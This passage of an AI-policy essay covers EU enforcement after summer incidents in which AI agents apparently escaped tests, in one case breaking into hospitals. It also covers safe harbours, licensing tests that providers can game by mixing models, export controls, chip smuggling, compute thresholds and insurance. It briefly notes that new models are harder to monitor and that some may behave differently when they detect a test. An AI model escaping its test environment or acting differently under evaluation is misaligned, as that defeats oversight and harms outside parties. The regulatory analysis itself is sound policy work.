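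The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that these companies either hadn't published the required summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright.

The August letters were binding, though lawyers and journalists have described them in different ways, partly because they bore the title "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can lawfully ignore a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. These letters concerned the models themselves, which a different article of the Act covers. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 91*, the provider "shall supply the information requested". Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that such requests would "become mandatory" in August.

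According to Euractiv, a company risks a fine for not replying to the Commission only after the Commission has sent a second request. A company that ignored the first request would be breaking the law but could gain some time.

Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that the companies that received the safety questions had replied. The previous Friday, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, asking how many there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk's summary of a report by Rapporteur, the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the incidents to October, so the November letters may have been a follow-up.

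In early December, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any proceedings will probably begin with an argument about whether the Act applies. The incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules to testing as such, but they do apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources described another option, treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. No court has ruled on either theory.

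### Early fines or more dialogue

Before the Commission's powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". One signatory, Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years.

Developers have to guess how likely the Commission is to punish them, and its early decisions are the best evidence they have. If a year of known violations passes without a fine, a developer may lower its estimate and stop complying, although the law hasn't changed.

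Dialogue has practical advantages, however. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents early, and fining them quickly might discourage other companies from doing the same. Virkkunen has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but only OpenAI and Anthropic are publicly known to have received the detailed questions. Competitors could conclude that early disclosure brings more scrutiny, although the two companies' incidents may have been the most serious.

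A fine would also damage the Commission's credibility if a court later overturned it, which is a real possibility given the dispute about testing. Fines carry a political risk too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

The two sides may be right about different violations. A company that ignores a formal request or answers it falsely is easy to prosecute, and the case wouldn't depend on whether the Act covers testing. Fining such a company would also make honest reporting more attractive. Companies that still refuse to explain their missing training-data summaries would therefore be good first targets, even though training data has little to do with catastrophe.

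For the summer's incidents, the Commission would learn more from testing the models than from imposing a fine. Waiting for dialogue to fail would also be risky. Starting gently makes sense when a regulator can tolerate a repeat of the violation, which isn't the case when an AI system breaks into hospitals.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders from the Commission to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU laws on privacy and cybersecurity.

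### Who signs up for protection

A government can also reward developers that volunteer to meet a stated standard by giving them legal protection, known as a safe harbour. The EU's Code of Practice is a mild version. Signatories get a recognised way to show the Commission that they comply, and under the Act the Commission must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. California's SB 813, the 2025 proposal for private certification bodies, went further by offering certified developers protection from some injury claims.

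The two designs differ most in how they treat developers that don't join. The Act still binds a developer that refuses to sign the Code. Suppose signatories carry out 90 percent of their legal duties because the Code tells them how, while other developers manage only 60 percent. If one of five equally risky developers refuses to sign, average compliance falls from 90 to 84 percent. Losing 20 percent of the developers therefore removes about 7 percent of the protection, a ratio of 0.33.

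SB 813 did not back its certificate with a similar duty. A developer that declined the certificate would have continued to face ordinary lawsuits. If one of five equally risky developers had stayed out, the scheme would have lost a fifth of its benefit, and the ratio would have been 1.

Who joins such a scheme depends on how strict the standard is. Suppose a certificate halves what a developer pays in injury claims:

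| Developer | Expected claims per year | Value of protection | Cost of a strict standard | Cost of a lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $40 million | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| Average | $120 million | $60 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| Careless | $200 million | $100 million | $150 million | $20 million |

Under the strict standard, the careful and average developers join, while the careless one stays out and keeps its full liability. The careful developer hardly changes because it was already doing most of what the standard requires, so most of the improvement comes from the average one.

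Under the lenient standard, all three developers join the safe harbour. The careless developer saves $80 million a year and may be hardly any safer, while the people it injures lose $100 million in compensation. Full participation can therefore mean that the standard is too lenient.

The best argument for a safe harbour is that ordinary lawsuits are slow and unpredictable. A developer that knows exactly what is enough to be protected may invest more than one that has to guess how a jury will rule in five years. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent against the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay. But lawsuits can expose internal documents that a certifier never saw. A sensible compromise would withdraw the protection from any developer that hid an incident or gave its certifier false information.

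OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's Code, but this hasn't protected them from investigation. The Code is therefore less attractive to join but safer for the public, because the Commission still scrutinizes companies that sign.

### Tests that a developer can pass by mixing models

If protection depends on passing a test, the test has to keep unsafe models from passing. *Incentive-Aware AI Regulations* (2026), a mathematical paper, studies schemes in which providers choose whether to apply for a licence. The regulator tries to set the terms so that a provider with an unsafe model expects to lose by applying.

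For example, applying might cost $10 million and a licence might be worth $20 million. A provider with a 90 percent chance of passing would expect to gain $8 million and would apply, while one with a 30 percent chance would expect to lose $4 million and would stay out without anyone having to catch it.

The paper proves that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly for some requirements but not for others, depending on whether a provider can pass by randomly mixing models that would each fail.

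Suppose a model may give harmful answers to at most 5 percent of dangerous requests and may wrongly refuse at most 5 percent of harmless ones. A provider has two models that each break one of these limits, and it randomly assigns half of its customers to each:

| | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals | Separate limits of 5% | Combined limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 0% | Fails | Fails (8%) |
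| Model B | 0% | 8% | Fails | Fails (8%) |
| Half of customers on each | 4% | 4% | Passes | Fails (8%) |

A regulator that tests a random sample of customers' accounts would find 4 percent of each error and approve the provider, although no customer has a model that meets both limits. If the rule instead limits the sum of the two rates, mixing doesn't help. In general, a rule resists this trick if every mixture of failing models also fails. (Mathematicians call such a set of failing models convex.)

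A combined limit would let a provider offset more harmful answers with fewer refusals. The regulator can reduce this problem by counting each harmful answer as, say, ten wrongful refusals. Providers would still find it hard to get around the rule by mixing models. A regulator with inside access could also find out how many models the provider is running and test each separately.

The proof doesn't cover models that behave differently when they detect a test. Such a model could pass under either kind of limit.

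### Regulating the company instead of the model

Developers can also avoid rules that apply to individual models by keeping a model outside the definition. They can train it with slightly less computing power than the threshold, or use it only inside the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose applying the main duties to the company instead. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research, whatever models it is training.

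Bank supervisors work partly by examining how a bank manages risk as a whole, rather than approving each loan. They expect good risk management to extend to loans they never see. An AI regulator could similarly examine a developer's security, testing procedures and control over internal AI agents.

Regulating the company rather than its individual models would make a rule more robust when a developer evades part of it. If a developer has ten equally risky models and two fall just below a computing threshold, a rule on individual models misses 20 percent of the developer's risk. A rule on the company still requires the same security and monitoring for all ten, though officials might not test the two they don't know about.

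A law requiring companies to keep control of their AI systems at every stage would also avoid much of the EU's dispute about testing, because nobody would need to decide whether a model had reached the market when it broke into someone else's computers.

The main objection to spending thresholds is that a small company can build a dangerous model. These thresholds spare start-ups expensive paperwork, but a start-up might adapt a powerful open-weight model for very little money. A law could cover any developer that is large or has a model with specified dangerous capabilities. But most duties in California's SB 53 apply only when both the model and the company's revenue exceed set thresholds, so they leave out a small company with a dangerous model.

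Duties on a whole company are vaguer than limits on a test score, so they leave more room for symbolic compliance. A company could also split itself up to stay below a spending threshold, unless the law counts companies under common ownership as one developer.

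## Rules placed on chip sellers, cloud providers and insurers

A developer that ignores a safety rule still has to buy or rent chips, and the law could also require it to buy insurance. A government can therefore regulate the chip sellers, cloud providers and insurers that deal with the developer. If these companies refuse to serve a developer that doesn't meet the government's conditions, it matters less whether the developer wants to comply.

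Rules on suppliers work best when there are few suppliers, customers can't easily replace them, and officials can inspect them more easily than they can inspect developers. Suppose each supplier independently has a 90 percent chance of following the rule. A non-compliant developer needs only one willing seller, so every supplier must refuse it. The chance of that is 73 percent with three suppliers and 4 percent with thirty. The rules also fail if the developer can smuggle what it needs or learn to manage with less.

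### Why chips are a point of control

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips to train but only a few to run. Governments can therefore control dangerous models much more easily before training than after it. The chips also come from very few factories. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the goods controlled to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

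Belfield proposes making access to chips conditional on oversight. Developers could accumulate enough chips for a frontier model only if they notified the government before large training runs, submitted risk assessments and accepted independent tests. Under a matching international agreement, a country could import the best chips only if inspectors had certified its regulation.

The threat of losing access to new chips would be strong. If that loss delayed a developer's next model by six months, refusing to comply would harm the developer as much as a six-month withdrawal order. But the chips it already owns would keep working, so the condition would limit its growth, not its current business. A developer that expected the rule could also stockpile chips.

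The United States has come closest to this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. Officials would have considered the security measures a buyer agreed to when deciding whether to license exports of advanced chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) adds that American and allied companies could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if they reported to the government and kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted the conditions.

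### How a cloud provider would check its customers

Many developers rent computing power instead of buying chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a government could cover most of it by placing rules on those five companies.

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but left it unclear whether they could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres sold computing power to Chinese customers. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the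 checks, which work roughly like this:

1. Before shipping chips to a data centre, the seller asks who will use them.
2. The data centre traces the direct and indirect owners of its customers.
3. If it will give a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, the seller needs a licence.
4. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping.
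5. If the data centre later starts serving such a company, it needs permission for the chips it already has.

The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that make a model "frontier" under California's law. A customer should therefore reach the limit long before it can train a model of that size.

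A customer that could train one model across ten data centres could rent 740 chips at each and finish training in about a year. The rule counts data centres together when they share a workload, but each has information only about its own customers. BIS would need reports from all ten to notice the pattern.

This rule screens customers by where they come from, not by their safety practices. A safety rule could use the same checks and require customers to show that they had filed a safety framework and accepted outside testing.

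The rule may not survive in court. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre could argue that BIS wouldn't have needed the bill if it already had that authority.

### Megaspeed and the smuggled chips

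Chip export controls are the longest-running test in AI of a rule placed on suppliers. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips bound for China in October 2022, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts, well before it used the same body of law against Claude Fable 5. The controls are meant to slow a rival country rather than to make developers careful, but they show how well a government can keep chips from a buyer it wants to exclude.

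Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips within about two years. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that these imports included at least 136,000 chips, of which Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American officials suspect that Megaspeed diverted chips to China. The company denies breaking the law, and prosecutors had announced no charges by late November.

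| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department starts investigating Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; American agents inspect a Megaspeed site |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department takes over the case |
| 16 November 2026 | The two departments confirm a criminal investigation |
| 23 November 2026 | The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to its trade blacklist |

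Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. If both accounts are true, the supplier had identified a suspicious customer and the government let the sales continue.

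The US blacklisted Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary only after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect the former executive of spying for China, which China denies. Until then, the department responsible hadn't blacklisted anyone since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Supplier rules still depend on whether an agency will act on what suppliers and inspectors find.

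Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Epoch AI's best estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One adds up alleged diversions, which come to almost 300,000, then allows for false allegations and for cases that nobody has discovered. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by how much each probably sells. (An earlier study by the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.)

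The two methods gave reassuringly close medians of 530,000 and 700,000. But the first assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Customs data separately suggest that the problem is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

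### What the controls achieved despite evasion

According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power, so smuggling increased that computing power by about half. But China still had only around a tenth of the world's total.

Judging the controls requires a guess about how much of the world's computing power China would have had without them. Suppose it would have had 25 percent instead of 9 percent. Perfect enforcement would have held it to 6 percent, so the controls achieved 16 of a possible 19 percentage points of reduction, and smuggling removed about a sixth of their potential effect. If China would have had only 15 percent, smuggling removed a third. Both guesses are crude, but they suggest that a supplier rule can be evaded on a large scale and still achieve most of its intended effect.

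The controls have had less effect on China's models than on its computing power. They slowed Chinese chipmaking and made it harder for Chinese cloud companies to expand abroad, but didn't prevent highly competitive models, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. DeepSeek trained two of its best-known models on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes this as innovation under constraint. Nvidia's design was legal, but it is an example of creative compliance.

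Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it outdated to treat American chips as a permanent chokepoint, partly because rising demand makes the controls hard to enforce. The controls may also encourage China to do without American suppliers. Brookings' *Ball game's over* argues that Chinese authorities no longer trust American chip companies and wouldn't let Chinese developers depend on them again. Cutting off buyers may therefore permanently end a government's leverage over them.

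But China can't yet replace what it has lost. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

By May 2026 the American government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 of those chips, made by Nvidia and AMD, to Chinese buyers, Lau and colleagues report. That is almost twice the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled by the end of 2025. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and President Trump said China had chosen not to buy them. The government's own reversal could therefore have weakened the rule more than smuggling did.

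### Why a fixed computing threshold covers less each year

Even a perfectly enforced limit on computing power weakens as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a developer needs 10^26 / g^t operations to match a model that once took 10^26.

Estimates of g vary enormously. The lowest that Barnett cites is 3, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the gain is several times a year and possibly ten or more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, gets only 1.6 when he holds the amount of data and the size of the model fixed. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 60. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works.)

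| Yearly efficiency gain | Share of 10^26 needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 63% | 39% | 24% |
| 3 times | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 10 times | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 60 times | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0.0005% |

If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years a developer could stay just below California's threshold and build a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10^26 operations. The 750 rented chips that originally needed over ten years to match a model trained with 10^26 operations would then need about 14 months, and after three years they would need less than five months.

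Small developers may not get the full benefit of efficiency gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales, and found that much of the rest depended on using more computing power. If they are right, a hold-out with a small cluster would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

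Legislators could lower the threshold every year, but to match a rate of 3 times a year they would have to cut it by two thirds annually, and the law would soon cover universities and small companies. Belfield expects thresholds to rise instead, so that they keep covering only the few largest models. A single fixed threshold would not serve either purpose for long, because one meant to find the most advanced developers should rise as they grow, while one meant to catch a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, has to fall.

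Barnett proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, as part of a wider agreement to halt frontier development. This would preserve the threshold, but efficiency research also makes useful AI cheaper, and ideas are much harder for inspectors to find than chips. Combining the threshold with tests of what models can do would probably be easier to enforce, although officials would learn of a dangerous model only after someone had trained it.

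### When a developer can't pay for the harm

Efficient training matters less if developers have their own reasons to be careful. One is liability, the duty to compensate people they injure. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it little reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it can't pay for all the damage it causes.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. It could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year. This precaution would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, so it is worth the cost. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion in a disaster, so the precaution would save it an average of only $50 million a year, and it doesn't take it. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $60 billion.

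The largest developers are worth far more than this on paper. But a valuation like Anthropic's depends on future profits and could collapse after a disaster, just when the victims needed the money. Even if the valuation held, it might not cover the damage from a severe pandemic, which could cost several trillion dollars.

Insurance can change the calculation if the insurer covers the whole loss and charges careful developers less. In the table below, the premium equals the average payout, and the costs include what the developer can expect to lose from its own $10 billion.

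| Developer's position | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100 million | $350 million | Skips it |
| Insured for $10 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Skips it |
| Insured for $100 billion | $1 billion | $800 million | Takes it |

The developer would never choose the last row voluntarily, because going without insurance costs it only $100 million. The law would have to require insurance with enough cover. With only $10 billion of cover, a disaster would still wipe out the developer's own $10 billion, and the developer would still skip the precaution.

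### When insurers improve safety

Insurance can also make people careless, since someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains in two steps when insurers do enough to outweigh it.

Insurance can help only if there is a problem for it to correct. The insured company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes, expect the government to rescue it, be overconfident, or cut corners to beat a competitor. Trout finds less potential for insurance in small accidents and faulty products, because unhappy customers already punish the company. That pressure may not work for a catastrophe, since a person who dies in an engineered pandemic may never have used the model that helped cause it.

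The insurer then has to be able and willing to reduce the risk. It can inspect customers, charge risky ones more, refuse to cover those that break its safety code, or pay for safety research. How much it does depends on the type of customer, risk and insurer, and on how the market works. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers undercharged to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

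Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but only with government intervention. He recommends a narrow law requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The insurer would be a specialised monopoly, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures. The law would stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary.

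A monopoly insurer has some advantages. Competing insurers might undercut each other's safety standards, and none would want to pay for research that helped its rivals. In a mutual, each developer pays for the others' disasters, so it has a stronger reason to watch them than the chemical companies had in Responsible Care, where a careless member did only some damage to the others' reputations. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it didn't fund the research.

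Some evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations, whose underground fuel tanks can leak and contaminate drinking water. In the 1990s, Michigan stopped paying for clean-ups from a state fund and left station owners to buy private insurance, which costs more for riskier tanks. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated in 2011 that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent.

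This is encouraging, but it compares private insurance with a state fund, not with having no insurance. Insurers had also seen thousands of leaks and knew that old tanks were riskier than new ones. No AI model has yet caused a disaster on the scale in the example, so an insurer would have to guess the risk. If its guess was half the true risk, the precaution would lower the premium by only $250 million, and the developer wouldn't spend $300 million on it.

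Funding is another obstacle. If five developers each paid the $500 million annual premium, the insurer would need 40 years to collect $100 billion. Until then, the government or other insurers would have to guarantee the rest. If the government did this for free, developers would again be protected from the cost of their own risks.

An insurance requirement has an advantage over many safety rules when compliance is partial, because an official can check whether a developer has a valid policy without understanding its models. It would also make developers bear more of the cost of a disaster, while the protection against lawsuits in California's SB 813 would do the opposite.

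### Objections to relying on suppliers

Supplier rules work best in concentrated markets, so a government that relies on them may become reluctant to break up monopolies. Large cloud companies can afford customer checks more easily than small ones. Exempting providers below a minimum size helps, since a data centre that rents out a few hundred chips would rarely reach the BIS limit. A monopoly insurer is a more serious worry because it could keep a new developer out of business by refusing to cover it. If the insurer were a mutual, the new developer's rivals would make that decision. The law could require the insurer to accept any developer that met published conditions, and an outside body could hear appeals.

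Customer checks also give cloud providers more information about their customers. A provider can learn who owns a customer and how many chips it rents without reading anything the customer stores, whereas inspecting every program would expose trade secrets and private data. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run will respond late, and the auditor learns nothing about the work itself. This may be enough to detect a large training run, but not to tell whether someone is using a finished model to design a weapon.

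The hardest problem is that suppliers have a financial stake in their customers. Nvidia earns more when it sells more chips. Google and Amazon both rent computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, and Google also competes with it. A supplier with such interests might overlook a partner's violations or use a safety rule to delay a rival. But a financial stake doesn't always keep a supplier quiet. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's own researchers found the flaw that led to the order.

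However, a government shouldn't depend on this. It can require suppliers to report large customers directly to an agency, and have officials check a random sample of the reports, as the engineers did with pollution audits in Gujarat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on someone verifying where chips go and who uses them, but don't provide a way to do it. Chips that report their location would help. In November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, a check that would have been useful at Megaspeed two years earlier.
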